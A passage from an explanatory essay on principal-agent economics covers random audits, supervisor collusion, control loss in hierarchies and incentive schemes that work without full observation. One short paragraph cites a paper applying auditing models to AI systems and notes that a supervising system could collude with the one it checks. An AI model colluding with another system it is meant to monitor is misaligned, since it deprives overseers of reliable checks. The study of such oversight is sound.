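Rare checks also save money only if people know roughly how likely they are to be caught. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested what people infer from the size of a penalty. In groups of three, one participant could take 1,500 points meant for the Red Cross. He knew the penalty, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the chance of detection, which another participant had chosen from a list running from 25% to 85%. Somebody who cared only about points would not have been deterred by any chance on the list if the penalty was the smallest,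 but a 55% chance would have been enough with the largest.

Becker's argument suggests that enforcers should check less when penalties are high. In an experiment with 675 participants, enforcers instead checked more when penalties were high, but only when a person had deliberately chosen the penalty rather than a computer drawing it at random. The potential takers, however, expected about the same chance of detection whatever the penalty was. An employer who raises the penalty therefore can't count on her staff to work out how often she checks.

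### Who checks the checker?

If the warehouse owner hires an inspector, she no longer has to drive over herself on nights when she expects to find nothing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies models of auditing to AI systems, notes that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore the commitment to check in this way, but could also collude with the subordinate.

The economist Jean Tirole analysed such collusion in 1986, using a model with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. Suppose the inspector finds the guard asleep. The guard loses $40 if the inspector reports him and gains $10 if the inspector keeps quiet, so he would pay up to $50 for the inspector's silence. The owner can prevent the deal by promising the inspector more than $50 for each report. That is more than the $30 she saves by catching the guard, but if the promise keeps the guard awake, she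 never has to pay it. A smaller reward is enough if bribes are awkward to pay. For example, if the guard could only offer favours worth half as much to the inspector as they cost the guard, $25 would be enough.

Large penalties make this problem worse. If the guard would lose $990, he would pay up to $1,000 for silence, and the owner would have to offer the inspector at least as much. An inspector who earns $1,000 per report also has a strong reason to invent one. In Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it. That assumption is reasonable when the evidence is a time-stamped photograph, but not when it is only the inspector's word.

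The owner can't judge the inspector by the number of people he catches, either. If all 100 guards sleep and he checks 5% of them, he catches five. If only ten sleep and he checks half of the guards, he also catches about five. The guards have a good idea of how hard he is working, but the owner sees the same number in both cases. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* examines the case where an authority sees neither how intensively its agent monitors people nor how much they misbehave.

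A supervisor could hire a second inspector to check the first, but then someone would have to check the second. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this old problem of who guards the guardians. The chain has to end somewhere, and he thought it could end with people who enforce the rules because they believe in them.

The chain can also begin with something the principal knows for herself. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) studies teams whose members use what they learn in their own work to judge their colleagues' work, as software engineers do when they review each other's code. Suppose a lead engineer and the two engineers she supervises have related problems, each with two possible answers. The right answer to the first engineer's problem matches the right answer to the lead's 90% of the time, and the right answers to the two engineers' problems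 match just as often. Finding an answer costs an engineer $10 worth of effort. An engineer who doesn't make the effort can only guess, and his guess will match the answer it is compared with half the time.

If she pays the first engineer $25 when his answer matches hers, that is just enough to get him to work, and his pay averages $22.50. The second engineer's problem is further from her own, and the right answers to the two problems match only 82% of the time. To get him to work, she would have to pay him about $25.60 on average if she compared his answer with hers, but only $22.50 if she compared it with the first engineer's. She can rely on the first engineer's answer because he has a reason to work whatever the second one does.

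The two engineers could instead check each other. But if each suspected the other of guessing, working would not improve his own chance of a match, so both might guess. Ichihashi and colleagues show that the cheapest contract that prevents this is a chain starting with the principal, in which each person is checked against the one before. The drawback is that even informative reports from further down the chain never affect the pay of people higher up. The principal also has a reason to keep everybody's work closer to her own speciality than would be ideal.

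### Patrols and complaints

The people affected by an agent's work may already know what he did. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways the American Congress can oversee government agencies. It can use "police patrols", which look for problems by examining a sample of what the agencies do, or "fire alarms", rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain. They argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which shift much of the cost to other people and draw attention to the problems voters care about. Critics had concluded from how little Congress patrolled that it was neglecting oversight.

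Rechecking only the claims that customers complain about can save a lot of work. The insurance office with twenty claims handlers deals with 1,000 claims a day. Suppose the handlers get 50 of them wrong, refusing 25 valid claims and paying 25 invalid ones. A supervisor who rechecks 100 claims at random will find about five mistakes. If 15 customers whose valid claims were refused complain, along with 15 whose claims were invalid, she can find 15 mistakes by rechecking only those 30 claims.

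But she will never hear from the 25 customers whom the office paid by mistake. If she relies on complaints alone, the handlers will learn that it is safer to pay when in doubt, and their mistakes will shift toward wrongful payments, which nobody complains about. Complaints also miss harm that the victims don't notice, such as a refusal that a customer wrongly believes is correct, and harm too small for any one person to bother reporting. Some victims may also stay silent because they fear retaliation. A few random checks are useful even in an office with a good complaints system, because they find both kinds of mistake in proportion to how often they occur.

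Complaints are also of little use if nobody acts on them. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes why companies like to deal with reports of misconduct internally. They can verify an allegation before it becomes public and prevent further harm, but they may be tempted to play down the allegation.

### Choosing how much to learn

Most of these examples treat a check as something that either happens or doesn't. A principal can also choose how thorough to be. Recall the waiter who needed a bonus to work for a private booking. If the floor manager catches slack with probability *q*, the bonus costs the owner 9.6/(0.3 + 0.5*q*) dollars on average. Suppose that the monitoring itself costs $20*q*:

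| Chance of catching slack | Average bonus | Cost of monitoring | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $32.00 | $0 | $48.00 |
| 38% | $19.60 | $7.60 | $52.80 |
| 50% | $17.50 | $10.00 | $52.50 |
| 100% | $12.00 | $20.00 | $48.00 |

She does best with monitoring at about 38%. Perfect monitoring would leave her with less than the $50 she could get by offering no bonus and accepting slack, because each extra bit of certainty saves less than the one before. If monitoring were expensive enough, she would choose none. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) includes a similar case, in which the principal pays for precision and the agent must also exert effort to produce the information. Whether the principal should have any information produced depends on both the cost of precision and the cost of the agent's effort.

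A principal who gathers evidence piece by piece also has to decide when to stop. Georgiadis and Szentes (2020), in *Optimal monitoring design*, proved that if each piece costs the same, she should continue until the evidence reaches either an upper or a lower threshold. For example, the supervisor whose glances at a salesman give the right impression 60% of the time could stop once one kind of impression leads the other by three. She would then judge him correctly 77% of the time, after about eight glances on average. If she always took nine glances and went with the majority, she would be right only 73% of the time. The threshold rule does better because she stops early when the evidence is clear and keeps looking when it is doubtful. Since the checking can end in only two ways, the best contract has only two levels of pay, which may explain why so many employers offer a single bonus.

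Employers who already have plenty of data still have to pay to process it. *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology* (Li and Yang, 2020) models a principal who can sort performance data into as many categories as she likes, but whose costs depend on how much information the categories carry. She groups results that give similar evidence of effort, so a coarse rating such as "satisfactory" need not mean the supervisor was lazy. If processing becomes more expensive, she may evaluate workers as a group.

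A principal can also choose what kind of evidence to look for. *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring* (Dai, Wang and Yang, 2019) models a principal who divides limited monitoring capacity between looking for evidence that the agent worked, which lets her reward him, and evidence that he did not, which lets her punish him. Evidence that he did not work is useless to her if she cannot punish him any further, as when the floor manager looked into the waiter's conduct only after failed bookings.

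The best monitoring plan may change over time. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) considers cases in which the principal cannot adjust the agent's pay and can only dismiss him, as when a medical board oversees a doctor. If the board wants the doctor never to slack, it should look for bad news at random times and end his practice if it finds any. As long as it finds none, its checks should become rarer but more thorough.

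*Dynamic Test Design* (2026) notes that the models of Georgiadis and Szentes and of Li and Yang assume the principal commits to a monitoring plan. The paper instead studies a principal who decides as she goes what to look for and how hard to look, while the agent can alter the evidence she will find.

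## What happens to control as an organisation adds levels?

Most of the supervisors discussed so far dealt directly with the person who did the work. In a large organisation, an order may pass through four or five people before anybody carries it out, and a report on the result passes back through the same people, any of whom can change either the order or the report.

### Distortion along the chain

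*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) considers large organisations that do not sell their output in a market, such as ministries, armies and churches. Officials distort the reports they send up. They also distort the orders they pass down, interpreting them to suit themselves, their section or a policy they strongly favour. Under many common conditions, these distortions build up from level to level. If four levels in turn each add 5% to the factory output reported to them, the top manager will receive a figure about 22% too high.

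Downs concluded that nobody can control everything a large organisation does, or even a very high percentage of it. Much of what people at the bottom do may have nothing to do with the goals of those at the top. He thought top officials know this, so they fear outside investigations and take great care to avoid them. He published the full theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

Messages can also change when nobody has a motive to change them. The economist Gordon Tullock, who spent nine years in the American Foreign Service, called this "whispering down the lane" in his 1965 book on bureaucracy. According to Econlib, he expected errors to increase exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also to increase with the complexity of the message.

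The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had tested such chains in the 1920s and 1930s. In his *serial reproduction* experiments, each person passed on a story, an argument or a drawing to the next. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites. A drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people redrew it. Participants were often satisfied that they had left out only unimportant details. Later experiments confirmed that longer chains produce more errors. An office memo is harder to garble than a story, though, because people can keep the original and ask its author what it means.

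### Williamson's model

The economist Oliver Williamson used Bartlett's results to explain why companies do not grow forever. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, called the part of a superior's intentions that gets lost between levels *control loss*. In his model, each subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of what his immediate superior intends. An organisation with *n* levels has *n* − 1 links between top and bottom, so the fraction of the top manager's intentions that the workers carry out is:

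control = *a*ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose a company has 10,000 workers and everyone above them has ten direct subordinates. The workers need 1,000 supervisors, who need 100 managers, who need ten directors, who report to one chief executive. That makes five levels, with four links between them. If each level carries out 90% of what the level above intends, the workers carry out 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of what the chief executive intends.

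Williamson's argument covers a loss in the quantity of information as well as its quality. Suppose each worker writes a one-page report, and each superior reads ten pages and condenses them into one. The chief executive then gets ten pages about the work of 10,000 people, even if nobody makes a mistake. She cannot ask for more because her attention is limited. Another Econlib essay suggests that organisations put up with such losses because they can gather far more information than one person could. The chief executive may lose most of it and still know more than she could have found out alone.

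Williamson stressed that control loss would occur even if all subordinates had the same aims as their superiors, and that conflicting aims would make it worse. Bonuses and penalties do not help when people share the same aims but lack information, like the waiter who never heard about the window table.

### Fewer levels or smaller teams

The company could remove levels by increasing each manager's *span of control*, the number of direct subordinates, but each subordinate would then get less of the manager's time. Reducing the span to five would require nearly six links instead of four, and about 2,500 managers instead of 1,111. At each link, the subordinate would then have to carry out about 93% of the superior's intentions to match the earlier 66%.

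Whether smaller teams are worth it depends on what causes the loss of control. The table compares two made-up cases. In the first, each link loses one percentage point for every subordinate the manager has, so all the loss comes from divided attention. In the second, each link loses five points regardless of team size, plus half a point per subordinate.

| Span | Links (average) | Control if all the loss comes from divided attention | Control if part of the loss is fixed |
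|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 75% | 64% |
| 10 | 4 | 66% | 66% |
| 20 | 3.1 | 50% | 61% |

If lack of time is what limits a manager's understanding of subordinates, smaller teams help because a manager with few subordinates understands them much better. If some of every message gets lost however much time the manager has, extra links do more harm. A company deciding whether to remove a level would need to find out which case it is closer to.

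In this model, the best span does not depend on the company's size. With *N* workers and a span of *s*, there are ln *N*/ln *s* links. If a fraction *a* of control survives each link, the control that remains is *N*<sup>ln *a*/ln *s*</sup>, and the same span maximises this for every *N*. A larger company still loses more control, though. With a span of ten and 90% surviving each link, it loses another tenth of its remaining control every time its workforce grows tenfold.

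### A limit on size

Managers' wages alone do not prevent growth. Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* recounts Martin Beckmann's 1960 argument that these wages rise roughly in proportion to the size of the firm. Williamson's limit on growth arises because output per worker falls as the firm grows, while wages per worker do not.

Suppose a worker who did exactly what the chief executive wanted would produce $200 a day after the cost of materials. Workers earn $80, and each level earns twice as much as the one below. With a span of ten, total wages, including those of the managers, come to about $100 per worker. If each link carries out 90% of the superior's intentions, the daily profits are:

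| Workers | Control | Profit per worker | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% | $46 | $46,000 |
| 10,000 | 66% | $31 | $312,000 |
| 100,000 | 59% | $18 | $1.8 million |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | $6 | $6.3 million |
| 10,000,000 | 48% | −$4 | −$43 million |

Total profit peaks at about 1.4 million workers. But if each link carried out 80%, the best size would be about 450 workers, and at 95% it would be more than the population of the Earth. The model therefore gives a reason for a limit, but predicting the limit would require measuring *a* far more precisely than seems possible.

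The table also gives no reason to build such a large company. Ten separate companies with 10,000 workers each would earn $3.1 million a day, while one with 100,000 earns $1.8 million. Large firms make sense only if they have an advantage that the example leaves out, such as expensive equipment that all the workers can share.

### Does the loss have to limit growth?

Some economists replied that good supervision could prevent the loss of control. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) found that this loss does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when their superior is watching them.

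In a simplified version of their argument, a worker produces $100 a day, idling is worth $10 to him, and he gets no pay if his supervisor catches him idle. An owner with five workers can watch each of them a fifth of the time. A wage of $50 is just enough to keep them working, because a worker who idles has a one-in-five chance of losing it. The owner keeps 5 × (100 − 50), or $250. If she instead watches twelve supervisors who each have five workers, she has to pay each supervisor $120, because she can watch each one only a twelfth of the time and they need more to lose. She keeps 12 × (250 − 120), or $1,560. With another level she could keep more than $60,000. Everyone works all day, so the added levels cause no loss of control. The supervisors earn more than the workers even though they are no more able.

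If employees can tell when someone is watching, they may work only then. If they did, each supervisor would supervise a twelfth of the time, and each worker would work for a fifth of that time. The losses then multiply much as in Williamson's model, and Calvo and Wellisz found that these losses may limit the firm's size.

Camacho and White (1981) challenged this analysis in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm*. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) regard the note as a mathematical refutation. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also object that Calvo and Wellisz treat control as a matter of effort. This objection seems right, because unannounced checks can keep a worker busy all day, but he will still do the wrong work if his instructions are garbled.

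In 1980 Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that monitoring can correct garbled messages as they pass between levels, so a firm can grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Suppose a message is a number, and each level adds a random error of typical size 10. If nobody corrects anything, the typical total error is 20 after four levels and 40 after sixteen. If each level removes half of the error it inherits, the typical total never exceeds about 11.5, however many levels there are.

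People in the middle of a hierarchy can correct errors in what they pass on only if they know something about the right answer from another source. A typist, for example, can correct a misspelt name by checking it against the staff list. Without another source, a manager could still stop errors from piling up by halving every figure she received, but she would also halve the true part of each figure. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the possibility of correction because a copy can never be more faithful than the original, but correction only requires a copy to be more faithful than the copy before it.

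Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined the models of Williamson and of Calvo and Wellisz with a third. Qian derived the fraction that each link carries out from people's incentives to work, rather than fixing it in advance, and let the firm choose wages, spans and the number of levels. In the best arrangement, effort and pay both fall from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom. As the firm grows, top managers work harder and earn more, while workers do less and earn less. According to Goubko and Mishin, Qian's firm still gains some profit from every increase in size, though less each time. Growth can therefore stay profitable even as control keeps getting worse.

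In Goubko and Mishin's model, growth has a limit if control loss is worse near the top of the hierarchy than near the bottom, and may have none otherwise. They found that reasonable values can produce either case. In McAfee and McMillan's *Organizational diseconomies of scale* (1990), the limit comes instead from private information held by people in the hierarchy, which makes the firm inefficient to a degree that depends on the hierarchy's length. Their model extends the problem of the chef, who exaggerated what his kitchen needed, to a whole chain of people.

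### Is control always lost in the end?

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go much further than Williamson. They argue that every organisation eventually becomes *uncontrollable*, meaning that the people at the top know too little even to work out what is wrong.

A simulation supports this. Its boss and worker are both honest and want the same thing, and the boss starts with perfect information. In each round, she gives orders and asks questions, and the quality of both depends on what she knows. The worker's answers depend on the quality of her questions, but she also receives a small, fixed amount of information whatever she asks. Random noise garbles the messages. In eight of ten runs of 100 rounds, control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. In the other two, it stayed high but collapsed when the simulation ran for longer.

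In an earlier version of the simulation, the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, and control went up and down but never collapsed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn thought the proportional relationship unrealistic, because experiments by Bartlett and others suggest that people distort information more when it makes less sense to them. They therefore raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2.

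A simplified version without random noise shows why that change matters so much. Let *I* be the boss's knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose garbling costs her 1% each round and the extra information adds 0.02:

next *I* = 0.99 × *I*<sup>*d*</sup> + 0.02, up to a maximum of 1

If *d* is 1 and a supervisor's knowledge has dropped to 0.9, it rises to 0.911 in the next round and keeps rising until she knows everything again. If *d* is 1.2, it falls to 0.892 and keeps falling until it reaches about 0.04. At this higher value of *d*, she can recover only if her knowledge stays above about 0.945. With random noise, a run of bad luck will eventually push it below that point. She then can't recover, because she gets the same small amount of extra information however little she knows.

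The conclusion that control is always lost therefore comes from the model's assumptions. The experiments give some reason to think that confusion leads to more confusion, but they do not show that the exponent is 1.2 or that a boss who has lost touch cannot get more help than usual. A real boss can order an audit or visit the factory, and is more likely to do so when results are bad. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think that such measures can only postpone the collapse, but they acknowledge that the model proves nothing and that nobody can directly falsify a prediction without a date.

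Their examples make a better case that organisations can lose control of one thing while keeping control of another. In the 1980s, one of the two came across a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone. The local government had not provided the transport it had promised, so the experts ran out of work after a few months at their desks. They were still there two or three years later. He thought the project's budget was probably in perfect order the whole time, and that nobody at the top knew the project was producing nothing.

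### Duplicate channels and other remedies

Downs thought that top officials need duplicate channels of information and ways to bypass the middle levels. These let them check how much the official channels distort information, even though the duplication looks wasteful. Suppose people along the way drop some reports, so that each report has a 66% chance of reaching the chief executive of the company with 10,000 workers. If a copy also goes up through a completely separate chain, the chance that at least one arrives is 88%. The second chain helps less if the same people work in both. It also helps less if people alter reports instead of dropping them, since the chief executive will see that the two versions conflict but may not know which to believe.

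Unilever's Dutch branch encouraged its works councils, which represent employees, partly because they gave management a second source of information. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn learned this from a former industrial relations officer at the company.

Bypassing levels shortens the chain. If the chief executive gives an order directly to first-line supervisors, it crosses two links instead of four, and 81% of what she intended survives. But there are 1,000 first-line supervisors, so she can talk to only a few of them about any one matter.

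Organisations can also select people who share their aims. Downs expected them to prefer this to indoctrinating existing members, because changing somebody's deepest goals is risky and expensive. Suppose conflicting aims cause six of the ten percentage points lost at each link and misunderstanding causes the other four. Selection that eliminated conflicting aims would then raise control from 66% to 85%.

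Tullock suggested limiting a hierarchy to work that is easy to supervise, giving people routine tasks, reviewing their work at random without warning, or accepting that they will have some autonomy. He also warned that no hierarchy can do certain tasks well, because one large enough to do the work would be too large to coordinate it. Setting up a new office to control the old one has a drawback too, because, according to one of Downs's laws, any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another.

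### Evidence from large organisations

Canbäck noted in *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale* (1997) that no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels. Walmart, the largest, had 910,000 employees in 1998 but has since passed two million, so a million was not a fixed limit. Canbäck's survey of earlier research suggests that unit costs stay about the same over a wide range of firm sizes and rise, if at all, only in very large firms. That would explain why large and small firms survive in the same industry.

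Canbäck then tested Williamson's later, broader account of the limits on size with data from 784 large American manufacturers. *Bureaucratic limits of firm size* (2003) reports that the disadvantages of size reduced both growth and profitability, while economies of scale increased them. This supports the idea that bureaucracy is costly, but distorted communication was only one of four disadvantages in Williamson's account, which also included weak incentives. The study also compared different firms rather than following each one as it added levels, so other differences between the firms may explain part of the result. Canbäck's survey also reports that large firms perform better when they consist of separate divisions. These divisions can settle many matters themselves, so fewer orders have to come from the top.

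In Goubko and Mishin's model, the effect of information technology on the number of levels depends on what the technology changes. If it makes managers more effective, each can handle more subordinates and the firm needs fewer managers. If it makes their work more standardised, each should have fewer subordinates and the firm needs more managers. Managers tend to pass unusual problems up to their superiors, so standardisation leaves middle managers with more problems they can solve themselves and makes them worth keeping. A single computer system could both make managers more effective and standardise their work.

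Computers have not flattened every organisation. Light's *People on People on People* describes how Congress and successive presidents kept adding layers of management to the American government over half a century. According to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, the top four ranks of the department responsible for the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory contained 10 layers and 56 senior executives in 1979. By the time a spying scandal at the laboratory became public in 1998, they contained 18 layers and 143 executives. With so many layers, it was hard to find anybody who could be held responsible. Brookings saw this as a bigger problem in the scandal than lost information, because many people in Washington had heard about the laboratory's weaknesses.

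## When can a supervisor get the wanted behaviour without full information?

In almost every example so far, a supervisor who lacked information lost something as a result. Economists have found several exceptions to the strong claim that this must always happen because full control requires full information. In these cases, the agent does what the supervisor would want even though she never sees him do it. Economists also know fairly precisely what each exception depends on.

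### Results that reveal the work

Holmström lists three cases in which a principal reaches the first best without observing effort. In the simplest, luck does not affect the result. Suppose polishing 200 glasses is the right evening's work for a kitchen hand. If the restaurant owner pays him $30 for 200 clean glasses and nothing for fewer, he will polish 200, and she does not need to watch him.

Harris and Raviv (1979) proved in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* that luck does no harm if the principal can measure it afterwards. Suppose a courier who works hard delivers 60 parcels on a dry day and 45 in snow. His employer can look up the weather, set the standard at 60 or 45, and adjust his pay by the full value of each parcel above or below it. The employer's income then depends only on the weather, and the courier bears every consequence of how hard he works.

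The arrangement fails when something the supervisor can't measure affects the results, such as a whole street of customers being out. It is also a weak counterexample to the strong claim, because she can infer how hard the courier worked from the parcels delivered and the weather, even without watching him.

### Selling the enterprise to the agent

If the agent does not mind risk, the principal does not need to know how hard he worked. In the earlier example, the waiter's effort raises the chance of a $100 booking from 50% to 80% and costs him $12. The owner could sell him the booking for $68, paid in advance, and let him keep the $100 if the company books. Effort then adds $30 to his expected income and costs him $12, so he makes the effort. The owner gets $68 whether or not the company books, as much as if she had watched him all week. Stole calls this selling the enterprise to the agent.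 Harris and Raviv proved that when the agent does not mind risk, no contract based on watching him can do better than one based on output alone.

The sale also works if the waiter has options the owner has never thought of, because a waiter who owns the booking will choose whichever course of action creates the most value. She calculated the $40 bonus for two known courses of action. The owner does not need to work out the sale price either, because several equally able waiters bidding against each other would push it up to $68.

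Taxi drivers who rent a cab for a fixed fee and keep the fares have a contract like this, as do farmers who pay a fixed rent. A farmer on a fixed rent keeps the whole harvest, so he has no reason to neglect the ploughing, unlike the French sharecroppers who used the landlord's cattle for haulage.

The waiter may not have the $68 he needs up front, and he will lose it one time in five. A smaller fee of $20 with a $40 bonus would also leave the owner with $68 here, but she would again have to rely on her knowledge of his options. If he can put down only $10, she keeps $58. He may also dislike the gamble. If he wants an extra $20 on average for taking the risk, he will pay at most $48, and she would rather let him slack and keep $50.

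The agent must also pay before he learns what the conditions are. Sappington points out that selling the enterprise is sure to be the principal's best plan only if institutions can hold the agent to the deal after he has seen the conditions. A waiter who had only promised to pay $68 would back out if he heard that the company had chosen another restaurant.

The sale must also include everything the subordinate's conduct affects. A waiter who owns one booking might promise the customer anything, because the restaurant's owner will bear the damage to its reputation. Some aims cannot be sold at all. Before the Revolution, French kings sold the right to collect certain taxes to private financiers, who kept whatever they raised above the agreed sum. This arrangement rewarded the financiers for collecting more tax but not for treating taxpayers fairly.

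### Outcomes that only slack could produce

In Holmström's remaining case, the supervisor can get the wanted behaviour even if the agent dislikes risk. Suppose a van driver's trip between two branches takes 40 to 60 minutes, depending on traffic, with every time in that range equally likely. A five-minute stop for coffee shifts the range to 45 to 65 minutes. His employer cannot tell whether a 55-minute trip included a stop, but can be sure that a 62-minute trip did.

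She can therefore pay a fixed wage and fine him only for trips of more than an hour. If each minute of rest is worth $0.40 to him, a five-minute stop is worth $2 and leads to a fine a quarter of the time, so any fine above $8 deters it. The same fine deters every stop of up to 20 minutes, because the chance of being fined rises in proportion to the value of the rest. An honest driver is never fined, so he bears no risk and needs no compensation for it.

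A late arrival proves dishonesty only if an honest trip never takes more than 60 minutes. If a burst water main occasionally makes an honest trip last 70 minutes, the supervisor can't tell from lateness alone whether the subordinate was dishonest.

### Mirrlees's extreme penalties

In 1974 the economist James Mirrlees found that a principal can come as close as she likes to the first best even when no result proves slack. Suppose results follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 1 if the agent works and 0 if he slacks. The two curves overlap everywhere, but very bad results are far more common among slackers. The principal pays a fixed wage and imposes a penalty only when the result falls below a cutoff. To deter slack, the penalty has to be:

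gain from slack ÷ (slacker's chance of the penalty − worker's chance of it)

| Cutoff | Worker's chance of the penalty | Slacker's chance of the penalty | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain from slack | Average cost to an honest worker, as a share of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 | 7.4 | 17% |
| −3 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 741 | 759 | 2.4% |
| −5 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 3.5 million | 0.35% |

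With a cutoff of −3, a slacker is about 43 times as likely to be penalised as an honest worker. To deter slacking, the penalty must be about 759 times the gain from slack, but an honest worker incurs it so rarely that his expected loss is only 2.4% of that gain. Lower cutoffs reduce this loss further, because the slacker's chance of being penalised, relative to the honest worker's, grows without limit. The loss never reaches zero, so the principal can approach the first best but not attain it.

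The table measures gains and penalties in satisfaction, so the result holds only if the supervisor can always make an agent more miserable. Most people reach a limit well before a penalty worth 759 times the value of an idle day. Someone who gains $10 by slacking, has $490 to lose and does not mind risk can face a penalty of at most 49 times the gain. That allows a cutoff of about −2, and an honest worker's average loss is then about 6% of the gain from slacking.

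The principal also has to know the exact shape of the distribution for very low results, which she almost never sees. An honest worker with one result a day would fall below −3 about once in 126 working years, so she could never check her figures. Small errors in them matter a great deal. Suppose that a flood or a power cut ruins the result one day in 1,000, however hard the worker tries. With a cutoff of −3, an honest worker's expected penalty rises from 2.4% of the gain from slack to 78%. With a cutoff of −5, it rises to about 3,500 times the gain.

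Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, and adds that the scheme performs poorly if the agent learns something about his prospects before choosing his effort, because an agent who can see that a disastrous result is impossible has no reason to work. Like Becker's case for rare checks and heavy fines, the argument depends on penalties that few employers could impose.

### Long relationships

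A supervisor can often judge a subordinate's behaviour much better from many outcomes together than from a single one. *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) showed that long relationships of fixed length can come close to full efficiency if neither side bothers to cheat for a very small gain. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) dropped that condition for relationships with no fixed end.

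The later article uses *review strategies*. Suppose the waiter tries for many private bookings, and the owner pays him $20 for each attempt, whatever the outcome. After 100 attempts, she counts the bookings. If there are at least 70, a new round begins. If there are fewer, she stops paying and he stops trying for some time before they start again. A waiter who always works will win about 80 bookings and miss the quota only 0.6% of the time, while one who never works will almost certainly miss it.

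The allowance of ten bookings protects an honest waiter from bad luck, but it also lets a waiter slack on a third of his attempts and still expect to win 70. Longer reviews reduce this problem because luck averages out. Over 10,000 attempts, an allowance of 100 bookings gives an honest waiter the same protection and leaves room to slack on only about 3% of attempts.

No court has to enforce this arrangement. Once the waiter has reached his quota, he can coast until the review, so the owner might be tempted to stop paying him. But the waiter would then respond by slacking for a long time. Radner also extended the result to agents who learn something about the circumstances before each decision. Principals often hire agents for this knowledge.

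Repeated attempts let a supervisor average out luck only if both sides care enough about the future. Making 10,000 attempts takes about ten months for a telephone salesman who makes 50 calls a day, but would take almost two centuries for a waiter with one private booking a week. The luck in different attempts must also be unrelated. If a better restaurant opens next door on the first day, it lowers the waiter's chances in every attempt, and more attempts won't average that out. Even in good conditions, cooperation is only one possible outcome. If each side expects the other to think only of today, both will act that way.

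Radner thought review strategies could be improved, because a quota, like a salesman's monthly target, stops motivating people once they have met it or can no longer reach it. He suggested giving the agent a share of any successes above the quota and making the penalty last longer for a larger shortfall.

### Comparing colleagues

An employer who can't wait for 10,000 results may be able to compare several people's results at once. Such comparisons help most when the same luck affects everybody. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) surveys the theory behind them.

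Suppose two waiters try for separate bookings, and both are more likely to succeed when companies have money to spend. If both work, each has an 11% chance of succeeding alone. If one slacks while the other works, the slacker's chance of succeeding alone falls to 5%. The owner pays a $200 bonus only to a waiter who succeeds alone. Working therefore raises a waiter's expected bonus by $12 (6% of $200), which just covers his $12 of effort. When both work, each waiter's pay averages $22, compared with $32 when it depended only on his own result. If a slacker could never succeed when a hard-working colleague failed, the average would fall to $12, the first best.

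The weakness is that both waiters would rather not compete. If they agree to slack, each wins alone 20% of the time and collects $40 on average for no effort, compared with only $10 after the cost of his effort if both work. Fleckinger and colleagues conclude that rewards for collective success are often safer where people work closely together.

Rivals can also gain by harming each other. Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo (2019), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, argue that a chief executive whose pay depends on beating competitors may compete so aggressively that he hurts his own shareholders. They found that firms were more likely to use such pay while they belonged to an illegal cartel, whose members had agreed not to compete, and often dropped it as soon as the authorities detected the cartel.

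Comparing agents also assumes that the principal knows what they can do. Kambhampati studied a principal who does not know all their options and wants a contract that works even in the worst case. In simple settings, each agent's pay should then rise when the other does well, whereas in a contest it would fall.

### Using what agents know about each other

Colleagues often see what the supervisor can't. Economists who followed Eric Maskin's work on the design of rules found that a principal can generally get the wanted behaviour without having the hidden information, if all the agents share it. Fleckinger and colleagues describe a scheme that Ching-to Ma devised in 1988 for agents who can observe each other's effort.

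Suppose each of the two waiters gets slightly more than $12 unless the other accuses him of slacking. An accuser receives $20 if the accused waiter's booking falls through, but pays $10 if it comes in. On average, he gains $5 if the accused waiter slacked and loses $4 if he worked. Each waiter therefore tells the truth about the other and expects the same in return, so both work. Neither accuses the other, and the owner pays hardly more than if she had seen everything.

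A similar method works for hidden information. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) showed that a seller can sometimes use what bidders know about each other to earn as much as if she knew what each would pay. In the wine cellar example, the job was worth $50 to the owner and would cost the waiter either $20 or $40. If the owner has two cellars and two waiters, and the two jobs are equally hard 80% of the time, she can pay each waiter $40, minus $26.67 if the other waiter says his own job is easy, or plus $6.67 if he says it is hard.

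A waiter's answer does not affect his own pay, so he gains nothing by lying. His pay averages $20 if his job is easy, because the other waiter's job is probably easy too, and $40 if it is hard. The owner gets both jobs done at cost and pays no information rent.

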